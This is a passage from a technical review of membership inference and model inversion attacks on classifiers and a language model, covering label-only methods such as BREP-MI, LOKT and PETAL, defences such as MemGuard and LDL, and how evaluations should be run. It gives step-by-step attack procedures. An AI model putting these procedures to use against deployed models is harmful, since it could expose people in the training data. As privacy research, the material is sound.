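The score-based attack has a higher AUC on all eight models, by 4 to 13 percentage points. At a false-positive rate of 1%, however, the label-only attack finds more members on six of the eight. Labels can't contain more information than scores, but the two attacks also differ in method. The label-only attack compares results for the same image across 256 models, while the score-based attack applies a general rule learned from four. The label-only attack also tests a series of altered versions of each candidate image, while the score-based attack uses only the scores on the original.

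The six reversals suggest that, at low false-positive rates, comparing an image with itself can matter more than seeing the confidence scores. Some of the differences are small, though, such as 174 members against 156 on the convolutional CIFAR-10 network. The target models also classify photographs too poorly for a developer to want to deploy them, with test accuracies of 19% to 32% on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10.

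A more informative experiment would run DHAttack and the version of LiRA that needs less computation on the same accurate model, with the same 256 shadow models. Neither Sanjaya and Mishra nor Du, Chen and colleagues did this, so their results don't show how much hiding confidence scores reduces the number of members an attacker can find at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

### A label for every pixel

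A segmentation model gives every pixel its own class instead of returning one label per image, for example to mark a tumour in a scan. *Segmentations-Leak* (2019) describes an attack that compares the model's scores for each pixel with the correct classes, examines the resulting map patch by patch, and combines the patches into one decision about the image. The arrangement of errors within a patch mattered. Chobola, Usynin and Kaissis (2022) found in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Semantic Segmentation Models* that segmentation models can be considerably more vulnerable than classifiers under some assumptions about the attacker.

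Hiding the scores probably helps less for segmentation models. A segmentation of a 256 by 256 image contains 65,536 labels. The attacker can count how many are wrong and see where they lie, so one query gives a finely graded measure of how well the model fits the image. Neighbouring pixels tend to be right or wrong together, which makes the map less informative than 65,536 independent labels, but still far more informative than one. Label-only results for ordinary classifiers may therefore not apply to segmentation models.

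### A label with an explanation

Explanations can also give away what the missing scores would have shown. *XposedMIA* studies services that return a label and an explanation of it. One common kind of explanation, LIME, fits a linear model to the classifier's behaviour around the input. If this model has weights $e$ and constant $b$, the attacker can estimate the boundary distance as

$$d = \frac{|e \cdot x + b - 0.5|}{\lVert e \rVert},$$

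much as in logistic regression. Another kind, a counterfactual explanation, returns an altered input with a different label. The attacker simply measures how much it differs from the original. In both cases the service does the boundary search for them, so they need only one query per candidate.

The paper tests two kinds of counterfactual on image classifiers. One blurs parts of the image until the label changes, and the other uses a generative model to produce a similar image of another class.

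| Explanation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred parts | 72.2% | 65.5% |
| Generated image | 84.3% | 75.3% |

*Balanced accuracy of membership inference from one explanation.*

With blurring, members needed more parts blurred than non-members before the predicted label changed, as one would expect if they lie farther from the boundary. With generated images, the attack did the opposite, classifying images with smaller changes as members, so the distance measured with generated images isn't simply the distance to the boundary. The attacker must therefore learn whether larger or smaller changes indicate membership, as well as the threshold. This takes some 30 to 100 examples whose membership the attacker already knows, which few outsiders have.

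The results for tabular data vary widely. On Purchase, one type of counterfactual reached 95.0%, compared with 69.2% for the gap attack on the same model. On Texas, LIME reached 64%, slightly less than the gap attack's 65.2%. The paper gives no true-positive rates at low false-positive rates, so it's unclear how many members an attacker could identify with confidence.

These outputs are hard to rank against labels and scores by how much they reveal. The service may run the model thousands of times to produce one explanation, and the scores for a single input aren't enough to reconstruct it. An owner who hides the scores but adds explanations may reveal more than before.

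### Language models that return only text

A language model works like a classifier that repeatedly picks the next word or piece of a word, called a token. Many commercial services show the chosen tokens but not all the probabilities behind them, so they offer a kind of label-only access. He, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* that measuring how robust the output is to small changes in a text hardly beats guessing whether the text was in the training data. These models are trained on most texts only a few times, so members and non-members differ very little, and even a one-word change is too coarse to detect the difference.

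Their attack, PETAL, instead estimates the missing probabilities. At each position in the text, the attacker gives the target model everything up to that point, has it produce one token, and measures how similar in meaning that token is to the actual next one. The attacker uses a different, openly available model to learn how similarity relates to probability, and then estimates the text's perplexity from the similarities. Perplexity is low when the target model gives the text high probability, which suggests that the text was in its training data.

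PETAL can be compared closely with a standard score-based attack because it estimates from text the same quantity that the other attack computes exactly from probabilities. He and colleagues tested both on Pythia, an open family of language models, using members from seven parts of its training collection and non-members from the matching test sets. On the model with 6.9 billion parameters, the score-based attack had an average AUC of 70% and PETAL had 67%. The best of the three attacks based on robustness reached 55%.

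The difference varied with the kind of text. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack that used probabilities found 48.8% of the members among GitHub texts, and PETAL found 44.4%. On scientific papers, they found 10.4% and 6.4%, respectively. PETAL's results, like those of boundary search, show that an attacker can partly make up for missing scores with more queries, which in PETAL's case means one per token.

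He et al. also tested PETAL on a benchmark of Wikipedia texts in which the members are older than the non-members. PETAL matched the AUC of 64% that the perplexity attack, which uses probabilities, reached on the same Pythia model. An attack may score well on this benchmark partly by telling old texts from new ones, so the tests on Pythia's own training collection are better evidence.

### How to make the comparison fair

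A model's owner can measure what hiding the confidence scores achieves by running both label-only and score-based attacks on the finished model. The following procedure avoids the problems in the published comparisons.

1. The tester uses one target model and one random set of members and non-members for all attacks. There must be enough non-members to measure the lowest false-positive rate of interest.
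2. Every attack gets the same extra images and the same shadow models. The tester decides beforehand whether attackers may train on the candidates, and applies this to both sides.
3. The tester compares the attacks at several equal query budgets, for example 1, 30 and 2,500 per candidate, and counts any queries spent on labelling extra images. A separate comparison can give each attack its preferred budget, as long as the report states it.
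4. The score-based side includes LiRA or a successor, every label-only attack run on labels computed from the scores, and a version of each label-only attack that keeps the scores for the altered images.
5. The tester uses one half of the candidates to choose the best attack on each side and the other half to measure it. Choosing and measuring on the same images would favour the side with more attacks to choose from.
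6. The report shows full ROC curves with logarithmic axes, as Carlini and colleagues recommend, so that readers can see the low false-positive rates. It also gives the number of images behind each point. If the owner can afford to train several targets, it shows how much the curves vary between them.

The fourth step builds into the test the fact that an attacker with scores can do at least as well as one with only labels. If a label-only attack still does clearly better, the tester has either made a mistake or chosen the wrong score-based attack in the fifth step. The distance between the two curves estimates how much protection the owner gains against the attacks tested by returning only labels. If the curves nearly coincide at low false-positive rates, hiding the scores has done little to protect that model.

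## Reconstructing training images from labels

An attacker without a candidate image can't test membership, but can still try model inversion, which produces a likeness of a chosen class. Researchers mostly test it on face recognition, where each class is one person. Most published success rates don't measure whether the likeness matches any photograph in the training set.

### Estimating the missing scores

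Some inversion attacks train a network to reconstruct an image from the classifier's full set of confidence scores. *Label-only Model Inversion Attack* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) uses the same design but estimates the scores from predicted labels. The attacker needs other images of the target class, such as a few photographs of the target person in profile.

1. The attacker adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to these images, submits them, and records the share $\mu$ that the target mislabels.
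2. The attacker converts this error rate into a typical distance from the decision boundary, $d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. This reverses the formula behind the noise attack on membership.
3. The attacker trains a linear classifier to separate the class from other images. If its weights are $w$, the estimated score for the class is $1/(1+e^{-d\lVert w\rVert})$.
4. The attacker divides the rest of the score evenly among the other classes.
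5. The attacker repeats this with different subsets of the images, then trains a network to turn the estimated scores into an image.

Suppose $\sigma = 0.5$ and the target mislabels 16% of the noisy images. The distance is then about 0.5. If $\lVert w\rVert = 3$, the estimated score is 0.82, and each of the other nine classes in a ten-class model gets 0.02.

On FaceScrub, a collection of photographs of about 530 actors, reconstructions that used the estimated top score had a mean squared error of 0.221. The error was 0.219 with the real top score and 0.179 with all the scores, so the estimate worked almost as well as the real top score. The attack also needs few queries, because it submits only noisy copies of the attacker's own pictures, about 20 per person.

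The results were much worse on CelebA, a larger collection of celebrity photographs with only about 20 images per person. All versions of the attack, including those that used real scores, produced average faces that showed neither the person's identity nor their gender. The attacks also failed on CIFAR-10. Even the FaceScrub faces are weak evidence of a leak, because the attacker trained the network on photographs of the same people.

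### Searching among generated faces

Later attacks don't need photographs of the target person. The attacker collects public photographs of other people and trains a generative adversarial network (GAN) on them. A GAN consists of a generator, which turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image $G(z)$, and a discriminator, which tries to tell these images from real ones. The generator improves until most values of $z$ give a plausible face. The attacker then looks for the $z$ whose face the target most confidently assigns to class $c$:

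$$\max_z\ \log P_c\big(G(z)\big).$$

Searching over pixels directly tends to produce meaningless patterns that the classifier still assigns to the class. The generator rules out most of these and supplies what faces have in common, such as the position of the eyes and the texture of skin. The attacker needs the target classifier only to find which possible face fits the class.

With full access to the target's weights, the attacker can calculate how to change $z$ to raise the confidence. Two full-access attacks, GMI and KED-MI, are often used for comparison. GMI improves a single $z$, while KED-MI also uses the target to train the generator and looks for a neighbourhood of suitable values. An attacker who sees only labels has to find which way to change $z$ by trial and error.

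### BREP-MI: moving away from other classes

*Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion* (Kahla, Chen and colleagues, 2022) starts from the idea that a face deep inside a class's region is more typical of the class than one near its edge. Its attack, BREP-MI, therefore moves away from the decision boundary, unlike boundary search for membership, which moves towards it.

1. The attacker generates random faces until the target labels one of them as the target person.
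2. The attacker picks 32 random points on a sphere of radius $R$ around that face's $z$, generates a face from each, and asks for the labels. The radius is 2 at first.
3. If some faces get another label, the attacker moves away from them:
$$z \leftarrow z - \frac{\alpha}{32}\sum_{n \in W} u_n.$$
Here $W$ is the set of points with the wrong label, $u_n$ is the direction from $z$ to point $n$, and the step size $\alpha$ is $R/3$, up to a maximum of 3. If the new face loses the right label, the attacker undoes the step and draws new points.
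4. If all 32 faces get the right label, the attacker records $z$ and increases the radius by 30%.
5. The attacker stops after 1,000 rounds without success at one radius and outputs the last recorded face.

Kahla and colleagues proved that, for a linear model, the average step approaches the direction that raises the class's lead fastest as the radius grows. In a deep network the boundary curves, so a very large sphere gives misleading directions. On CelebA, all 300 attacked identities reached a radius of 7.43. A separate classifier recognised 23% of the faces recorded at radius 2 and 72% of those at 7.43. The success rate was lower for the few identities that reached a radius above 16, but an attacker can't tell when this happens.

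The table shows how often the separate classifier recognised the intended person. LB-MI is an attack that trains an inversion network on confidence scores.

| Attack | Access | CelebA | PubFig83 | FaceScrub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMI | full | 32.0% | 24.0% | 19.0% |
| KED-MI | full | 82.0% | 62.0% | 48.0% |
| LB-MI | scores | 1.7% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| BREP-MI | labels | 75.7% | 66.0% | 35.7% |

*Success rates on target models with 1,000, 50 and 200 people, using images of 64 by 64 pixels.*

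BREP-MI comes close to KED-MI on CelebA and does much better than LB-MI, but the gap with LB-MI doesn't mean that labels are more useful than scores. LB-MI has no GAN, and although it learns from real sets of scores, it produces a typical face from an artificial set, with 1 for the target person and 0 for everyone else. Kahla and colleagues note that, in theory, a score-based attack should do at least as well as theirs.

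One estimate is that the attack takes 10,000 to 16,000 queries per person. A later measurement on CelebA found that it took 18 million queries in total, or about 60,000 for each of 300 people. The stopping rule probably explains most of the difference. Reaching a radius of 9.65 took about 500 rounds on average, or 16,000 queries, but the attack stops only after 1,000 unsuccessful rounds, which use at least another 32,000 queries.

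### LOKT: attacking a copy

Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2023) made that measurement in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer*. Their own attack, LOKT, copies the target classifier and then runs a full-access attack on the copy.

The simplest way to copy the target classifier is to train a new model on public photographs that the target has labeled. On CelebA, this had a success rate of only 5.9% because the target assigned hardly any public faces to some of the people. LOKT generates suitable faces instead.

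1. A generator receives random numbers and the label of a person, and produces a face.
2. The target labels this face, often as someone other than the requested person.
3. A second network learns to tell generated faces from public photographs and to predict the target's labels.
4. The generator learns to produce faces that the second network takes for real and assigns to the requested person. The attacker repeats these four steps many times.
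5. The target labels another 500,000 generated faces. The attacker trains three more networks on them and attacks these with PLG-MI, a full-access method newer than KED-MI.

With only the second network as the copy and the same final attack as in the simple approach, the success rate rose from 5.9% to 42.1%. The complete LOKT method reached 93.9% on CelebA, 80.0% on PubFig83 and 58.6% on FaceScrub, compared with 73.9%, 55.6% and 40.2% for BREP-MI in the same experiments. LOKT's success rates are also higher than KED-MI's, but its newer final attack explains the difference, so the comparison doesn't show that labels are more useful to an attacker than weights.

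A copy trained only on labels can show which faces the target is most confident about. Nguyen and colleagues' explanation is that networks learn common patterns first, so a face that is typical of a person tends to get high confidence from both the copy and the target.

LOKT used 12.7 million queries on CelebA, fewer than BREP-MI's 18 million for the same 300 people, and its copy of the target model covers all 1,000 people without further queries. For one person, however, BREP-MI needs about 60,000 queries, while LOKT still needs nearly all of its 12.7 million. *From Head to Tail* (2025) treats such query counts as impractical and proposes using few queries to compromise as many people as possible, by concentrating on those to whom the target initially assigns the most images. Who these people are depends partly on the attacker's generator, so an attack that fails on one person may succeed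 with a different generator.

### Diffusion models trained on the target's labels

In *Unstoppable Attack*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) use a diffusion model, a generator that learns to remove noise from images. Their attacker queries the target classifier with public photographs before training the generator, then queries it again at the end to choose among the results.

1. The target labels every public photograph, although none of the people in them need be among its classes.
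2. The attacker adds a random amount of noise to each photograph and trains a network to predict the noise, given the noisy image and the target's label. In a tenth of cases the network doesn't receive the label, so that it also learns what faces look like in general.
3. To produce a face for class $c$, the attacker starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. At each step the predicted noise is
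$$\tilde\varepsilon = (1+\omega)\,\varepsilon_c - \omega\,\varepsilon,$$
where $\varepsilon_c$ is the prediction with the label, $\varepsilon$ is the prediction without it, and $\omega$ sets how strongly the label guides the result.
4. The attacker corrects the brightness, submits randomly cropped and flipped versions of each face, and keeps the faces that most often retain the right label.

Liu and colleagues attacked a model trained on FaceScrub photographs of 530 people, using CelebA photographs of other people. The intended person was the separate classifier's top prediction for 56.1% of the reconstructed faces and among its top five for 84.5%. PLG-MI, which had full access to the model, scored 56.2% and 82.9%, and GMI scored 30.8% and 58.7%. LB-MI's inversion network, which the researchers trained here on labels instead of confidence scores, scored 4.3% and 13.8%. These figures aren't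 directly comparable with the earlier FaceScrub results, which come from models trained on 200 people.

Labelling takes about 196,000 queries for all 530 people, or about 370 per person. If the attacker generates 12 faces per person and tests 100 altered versions of each, selection adds 1,200 queries per person. The total is about 830,000 queries, a small fraction of LOKT's query budget.

Stronger guidance makes the faces easier for a classifier to recognise but less like the real photographs. When Liu and colleagues raised the guidance strength $\omega$ from 1 to 8, the share of faces recognised rose from 33.9% to 57.9%, but a standard measure of visual difference from the person's photographs also rose, from 0.202 to 0.223. The share of faces recognised therefore only partly measures how much an attack reveals.

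### When another classifier recognises the face

Apart from the pixel errors, every measure of success so far comes from an evaluation classifier. Researchers train this classifier on the target's private photographs but give it a different architecture, and they count a reconstruction as successful if the classifier recognises the intended person in it. A separate classifier is necessary because it is easy to produce images that the target itself assigns to the intended person. In one test in *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (Liu and Zhu, 2026), a palmprint model assigned 94% of BREP-MI's images to the intended person, while the evaluation classifier did so for only 20%. Liu and Zhu report "strict success", which requires both models to recognise the intended person.

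A classifier used to evaluate reconstructions can make the same mistakes as the classifier under attack. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (2025) examined failed reconstructions from two full-access attacks and found that evaluation classifiers accepted between 74% and 98% of them as the target person, compared with fewer than 1% of natural photographs of other people. The proposed explanation is that reconstructions can contain adversarial features, which are patterns that mean nothing to a person but mislead a classifier. These patterns often also mislead other classifiers trained on the same data for the same task.

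Suppose 60 of 100 reconstructions show the intended person, and the evaluation classifier accepts all 60 and 90% of the other 40. The reported success rate would be 96%. One of the two attacks was PLG-MI, which is also the last step of LOKT, so LOKT's figures may have the same problem. BREP-MI doesn't use a network's gradients, which might make such patterns less common in its results, but it still selects for whatever keeps the target's label stable.

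Nguyen and colleagues showed people five real photographs of each of 50 celebrities and asked which of two reconstructions looked more like the person. Participants chose LOKT's reconstruction over BREP-MI's 64.3% of the time. This supports the ranking of the attacks, but the preferred reconstruction may still look little like the person. A stricter test would ask people to use a reconstruction to pick the person out of a line-up that includes similar faces.

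Many papers also report the distance between a reconstruction and the nearest private photograph of the person, measured in the evaluation classifier's internal features. An attack can have a higher success rate than another and still produce faces that are farther away by this measure. On CelebA, the version of LOKT that attacks only its second network succeeded more often than BREP-MI (81.0% against 73.9%), but its faces were slightly farther from the real photographs.

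None of these measures shows that an attack has recovered a particular training photograph. Two photographs of a person can differ in pose, lighting, clothes and background, and an accurate classifier gives them the same label. Recovering one of them requires information specific to that image, and Liu and Zhu distinguish this from the information needed to recover an identity. They reconstructed specific inputs from a face model's intermediate features, which a label-only attacker never sees. The reconstructions scored 0.96 from an early layer and 0.62 from a later one, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical.

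An auditor can test whether an attack reconstructs the training photographs by setting aside some pictures of each person before training. If the reconstructions are no closer to the training photographs than to the held-out ones, the attack has recovered the person's appearance and nothing specific to the training images. This may do little harm to someone whose face is already public, but it can be serious for someone in a confidential database, because the attacker may be able to identify them from the likeness.

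### What the public images contribute

The choice of public images can change the success rate as much as the choice of attack. When Kahla and colleagues trained the generator on FFHQ, a varied collection of faces from another source, BREP-MI's success rate against the same CelebA model fell from 75.7% to 46.0%. KED-MI's fell from 82.0% to 48.3%, although it had full access to the weights. On PubFig83, the change raised BREP-MI's success rate from 66.0% to 80.0%. The original PubFig83 generator had been trained on only 33 people, too few to produce a wide range of faces. A low success rate may therefore mean only that the attacker had a poor generator.

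The identity in a reconstructed face still comes from the target classifier. A face drawn at random from the generator would match a given person in the 1,000-person CelebA model about once in a thousand tries, while BREP-MI succeeds three times in four. The generator was not trained on images of these people, so the information that identifies them must come from the target's labels. Details that do not affect those labels, such as a collar or the exact lighting, come from the generator and reveal nothing about the training photographs.

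Liu and colleagues tested the diffusion method on a target trained on the handwritten digits 0 to 4, giving the attacker only images of the digits 5 to 9. The target labels many 7s and 9s as 1, so the attacker's generator learns to draw a 1 from them. The evaluation classifier accepted 76% of the generated images as the intended digit. In the same way, a reconstructed face combines features of the strangers whom the target mistook for the person. Reconstruction worked better with more of these strangers. The success rate was 68.2% for people to whom the target assigned over 750 public images, compared with 56.1% overall. Adding real photographs of 296 of the people the target was trained to recognize to the public set didn't help (54.2%), possibly because they averaged only about 23 photographs each, among hundreds of strangers per label.

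An attacker can produce likenesses of everyday classes with almost no information from the target classifier. In *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the attacker knows what each class means, asks an image generator such as DALL-E for pictures of it, and discards those that the target assigns to another class. For the class "wart", the first picture that passes is already a fair likeness, though the target has revealed only that it labels that picture "wart". A reconstruction shows a leak only if it contains something the attacker couldn't have got from the class name and public images.

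To measure how often the attack produces a person's likeness by chance, a tester can repeat it on a model trained without that person, using the same generator and query budget. That model would have no label for the person, so the tester can train it with their label on photographs of someone else. The tester then uses the evaluation classifier, which was trained on the real person, to check how often the attack's images match them.

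### Palmprints, irises and models with rounded weights

Liu and Zhu extended the comparison beyond faces in 2026. They allowed BREP-MI 100,000 queries per person, not counting the search for a starting image, and compared it with RL-MIA, an attack that learns from the confidence scores in up to 10,000 trials per person.

| Target model | Test accuracy | BREP-MI (labels) | RL-MIA (scores) |
|---|---|---|---|
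| Faces, 530 people | 79.0% | 52.1% | 57.9% |
| Palmprints, 50 people | 99.0% | 20.0% | 54.0% |
| Irises, 150 people | 95.2% | 66.0% | 90.7% |

*Strict success.*

Scores do help here, which supports the view that the score-based attack in the 2022 comparison was weak. Hiding the scores makes little difference for faces but cuts the number of recovered palmprints by more than half. Liu and Zhu suggest that palmprints are hard to reconstruct because local lines distinguish one person's palm from another's, and a generator may not be able to reproduce them.

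The ranking of the label-only attacks also changes. On several iris models with reduced precision, LOKT's strict success was 3% to 7%, while BREP-MI's was 51% to 63%. The diffusion method also recovered few palmprints. LOKT's large lead on celebrity faces is therefore weak evidence of how it would rank on other kinds of image, and an auditor should run more than one attack.

The study is mainly about quantisation, which rounds a network's weights and intermediate values to fewer bits so that it can run on small devices. In the palmprint results, quantisation had no consistent effect on how well the training data was protected, although rounding discards information and so might be expected to help.

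| Precision | Test accuracy | BREP-MI | RL-MIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 99.0% | 20% | 54% |
| 8 bits | 98.0% | 30% | 40% |
| 6 bits | 98.0% | 18% | 28% |
| 4 bits | 60.1% | 20% | 32% |

Each of the 50 people counts for two percentage points, so some of these differences may be due to chance. But at 4 bits the model loses much of its accuracy, yet BREP-MI recovers the same number of people as before. On irises, 4-bit rounding cut RL-MIA's success from 90.7% to 34.0%, but it also cut the model's accuracy from 95.2% to 21.3%.

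Liu and Zhu then adjusted the rounding to restore accuracy while limiting how far apart the classes move. This gave a 4-bit palmprint model 96.6% accuracy, with strict success rates of 12% for BREP-MI and 26% for RL-MIA. On irises the same approach restored accuracy to 92.7%, but BREP-MI still succeeded for 62.7% of people and RL-MIA for 86.7%. Quantisation can help in particular cases, but a developer has to attack the rounded model to find out whether it does.

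### Adaptive attacks and robustness

A weak attack can also make a defence look better than it is. Nguyen and colleagues tested two defences that change how the developer trains the model. BREP-MI succeeded 37.4% and 39.2% of the time against them, down from 73.9% without a defence, but LOKT still succeeded about 60% of the time against both.

Full-access attacks can also underestimate how much a defended model reveals. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, took a standard attack, replaced the loss it minimises and raised its learning rate (step size) tenfold. On FaceScrub, success rose from 10.5% to 69.2% against one defence, from 40.1% to 87.3% against another, and from 82.3% to 96.9% against an undefended model. The defences had mostly made the standard attack's search harder, while leaving much of the information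 in the model.

Smith and colleagues also scored the same reconstructions with a second evaluation classifier, trained to resist adversarial examples. The success rate rose from 43.0% to 90.1% for a target classifier that was also trained to resist them, but fell from 82.3% to 46.3% for an undefended target. The choice of evaluation classifier alone can therefore roughly double or halve the reported success rate.

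Models that resist adversarial examples better tended to leak more when tested with stronger attacks and the second classifier. Smith and colleagues fitted this relationship on undefended models and three older defences, then used it to predict how much models with other defences or training methods would leak. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, the predictions scored 0.74, compared with 0.60 for the standard attack and classifier. Robust models probably leak more because they rely on features people can see, such as the shape of a nose, which a generator can reproduce. Other models rely more on faint patterns that help classification but don't show a recognisable face.

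If this relationship holds generally, a developer who makes a face-recognition model harder to fool may also make its faces easier to reconstruct. One model in the study leaked very little even under the adapted attacks (5.8% on FaceScrub), but its developers had deliberately made it less robust to achieve this. Smith and colleagues leave open whether a practical defence can limit leakage without reducing robustness. They didn't test label-only attacks, but these may well follow the same pattern. BREP-MI can only move between faces that the generator can produce, so it too should work best when visible features determine the label.

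## Changing what the model answers

An owner who has already trained a classifier can still change its answers. The easiest change is to stop returning confidence scores. Some owners want to keep them, because a doctor may need to know that melanoma was a close second, so they distort the scores instead. More drastic defences also change some of the labels.

### Distorting the scores

*MemGuard* (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known defence of this kind. Many score-based attackers train a second classifier to predict "member" or "non-member" from the target's scores. Small, well-chosen changes to its input can mislead this classifier, as they can any other.

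1. The owner trains a membership classifier of their own, as a stand-in for the attacker's.
2. For each query, the owner looks for a change to the scores that leaves this classifier guessing. The new scores must still add up to one, and the same class must come out on top.
3. The owner applies the change with a certain probability, chosen to keep the average distortion within a fixed budget.

Jia and colleagues insist on keeping the label because even a 1% loss of accuracy may be intolerable in medicine or finance. If $h$ is the original model and $h'$ the defended one, then for every input $x$

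$$\arg\max_i h'(x)_i = \arg\max_i h(x)_i.$$

MemGuard distorts the model's scores but doesn't change the predicted labels, so it can't stop a label-only attack. An attacker can always ignore the scores and use the label, so MemGuard can never protect the training data better than returning the label alone. Its only advantage over doing that is that honest users still get some scores.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested a version of MemGuard that may change the scores in any way that preserves the label.

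| Dataset | Gap attack | Scores, no defence | Scores, MemGuard | Labels, with or without MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 67.1% | 86.1% | 50.0% | 87.4% |
| Texas | 73.9% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 80.3% |
| Location | 72.1% | 92.6% | 50.0% | 89.2% |
| MNIST | 53.2% | 55.7% | 50.0% | 57.8% |

*Balanced accuracy of membership inference.*

The score-based attack's accuracy fell to that of random guessing because the attacker had tuned it on shadow models without MemGuard, so it relied on high scores that the defended model no longer gave. Choquette-Choo and colleagues call this kind of defence confidence masking, and expect rounding the scores or reporting only the top few classes to fail in the same way.

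Their results suggest checking for masking by comparing a score-based attack with the gap attack. An attacker who sees scores and knows the true label can always use the gap attack, so a score-based attack that does worse is a sign of masking. On Purchase it did 17 percentage points worse. Passing the check proves little, because a score-based attack with 74% accuracy on Texas would pass even though an attack using only labels reaches 80.3%. The check is also useless at low false-positive rates, where the gap attack identifies almost no members. A tester has to run an attack such as DHAttack or OSLO on the defended model at those rates.

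Masking has remained popular. HAMP, a 2023 defence, trains the model to be less confident and then also flattens its scores. *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense* (2025) describes the flattening as replacing every set of scores with a low-confidence set that keeps the same predicted label. In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026), a label-only attack on HAMP identified 28.5% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. These members were canaries, images that the tester plants in the training set with a wrong label. A model that returns the planted label has almost certainly memorised the image. The figure therefore shows how exposed the worst-protected images can be, and an attacker would identify a much smaller share of ordinary images.

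### Rebuilding the input

*DIFFENCE* (Peng, Naseh and Houmansadr, 2023) changes each submitted image before it reaches the classifier, so that a member no longer exactly matches the image the classifier was trained on. The service adds some noise to the image and uses a diffusion model to remove it, which alters fine details but not the content. It makes 30 reconstructions this way and discards those that get a different label from the original. It then picks one of the rest whose confidence falls in a range common to members and non-members, and returns the scores for that one.

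On average over three image datasets, Diffence lowered the accuracy of the best score-based attack from 77.7% to 65.4%. It added 57 milliseconds per query, while MemGuard added more than half a second. But Diffence is designed to keep every predicted label unchanged. Peng and colleagues say it doesn't directly counter label-only attacks, and they leave these out of their main comparison.

In the Diffence paper, one CIFAR-100 network had a training accuracy of 100% and a test accuracy of 78.4%, so the gap attack is right 60.8% of the time. Diffence reduced the accuracy of the best score-based attack on that network from 74.5% to 63.0%. On a network trained with HAMP, it reduced the best attack's accuracy from 65.9% to 61.5%, which is exactly what the gap attack would score. Diffence removes most of the advantage an attacker gains from seeing the scores as well as the label, but it can't reduce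 attack accuracy below that of the gap attack.

Peng and colleagues consider this acceptable because label-only attacks are weaker and because other defences, including HAMP, resist them. The result on canaries contradicts their claim about HAMP. They also describe averaging the predictions over all the reconstructions instead. This can change labels, so it might hinder label-only attacks too, but accuracy is no longer guaranteed to stay the same.

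### Averaging over noisy copies

Boundary search works because members tend to lie farther from the decision boundary than non-members. *LDL* (Rajabi, Sahabandu and colleagues, 2022) describes a defense intended to hide this difference without retraining the model. For each query, the service makes several copies of the input, adds random noise to each, averages the model's outputs and returns the top class. The aim is to stop small changes to an image from affecting its label, whether or not the image is a member.

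Rajabi and colleagues tested LDL against boundary search, the noise attack and attacks tuned on shadow models. On four image datasets, boundary search fell to about the level of the gap attack if the attacker knew the true labels, and to about 50% if they didn't. However, this comparison used the gap attack on the undefended model, and LDL changes the accuracies that attack depends on. For tabular data, where LDL flips random entries instead of adding Gaussian noise, the published accuracies are enough to calculate the gap attack's result on the defended model.

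| Dataset | Defence | Accuracy, members | Accuracy, non-members | Reported attack | Gap attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | none | 100% | 65.5% | 85.8% | 67.3% |
| Purchase | LDL | 59% | 13.5% | 69% | 72.8% |
| Location | none | 100% | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Location | LDL | 98.5% | 15.5% | 80.3% | 91.5% |
| Texas | none | 100% | 54.5% | 83.5% | 72.8% |
| Texas | LDL | 36% | 17% | 62% | 59.5% |

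*The last column follows from the two accuracies. LDL rows use the strongest noise reported for each dataset.*

On Location, LDL's noise hardly affects members but ruins the model's accuracy on non-members, so an attacker with one query per record would now be right 91.5% of the time. The reported drop in attack accuracy, from 92.5% to 80.3%, therefore overstates the protection. On Purchase, too, the reported attack does worse than the gap attack, which is the sign of masking. The likely reason is that the service now runs the noise attack itself, by adding the noise, counting the outcomes and reporting whether the label survived. The gap attack got weaker only on Texas, where the defended model classified about 17% of new records correctly.

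Images may fare better, since Gaussian noise changes their labels less often, but there is little reason to expect smoothing to remove the difference altogether. In nearly all of Li and Zhang's tests, smoothed classifiers still had a larger certified radius for members than for non-members. Rajabi and colleagues give a formula in which the attack's success falls towards 50% as the noise grows, but they assumed this behaviour and fitted the constants to their results. They acknowledge that LDL has no formal guarantee.

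### Smoothing against reconstruction

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Privacy*, apply almost the same mechanism to model inversion. The service classifies $N$ noisy copies of each input and returns the label that most of them get. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the top class wins at least a share $p_A$ of noisy copies and no other class more than $p_B$, the certified radius, within which the label can't change, is

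$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Someone who sees only the label therefore can't tell which input within that distance produced it. This protects the person who submits an image. This guarantee doesn't cover whether an image was in the training set, and Jin and colleagues didn't test membership inference.

They did test BREP-MI, the label-only attack that moves a generated face away from the decision boundary. They used it to try to reconstruct the faces of 100 of the 1,000 people the target model recognised.

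| Defence | Accuracy | People reconstructed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 73% |
| Robust Privacy, $\sigma = 0.03$ | 100% | 44% |
| Robust Privacy, $\sigma = 0.05$ | 98.4% | 21% |
| Robust Privacy, $\sigma = 0.08$ | 81.6% | 8% |
| Differentially private training, less noise | 97.3% | 44% |
| Differentially private training, more noise | 61.7% | 17% |
| Random label in some answers | 95.4% | 71% |

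*Robust Privacy with 100 noisy copies per query.*

At $\sigma = 0.1$, the attack's success fell to 4%. At $\sigma = 0.08, increasing the number of copies from 10 to 100 raised accuracy from 78.3% to 81.6% and cut the attack's success from 12% to 8%, but each answer then takes 100 runs of the model. The comparison with private training is weaker evidence than it appears, because those models had an $\epsilon$ above three million, which is too large to guarantee any privacy.

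Jin and colleagues measured accuracy on one photograph per person, and the unprotected model got all 1,000 right. That is unusually good for a face classifier of this kind, so the photographs may have come from its training set. If they did, the loss of accuracy on new photographs could be larger.

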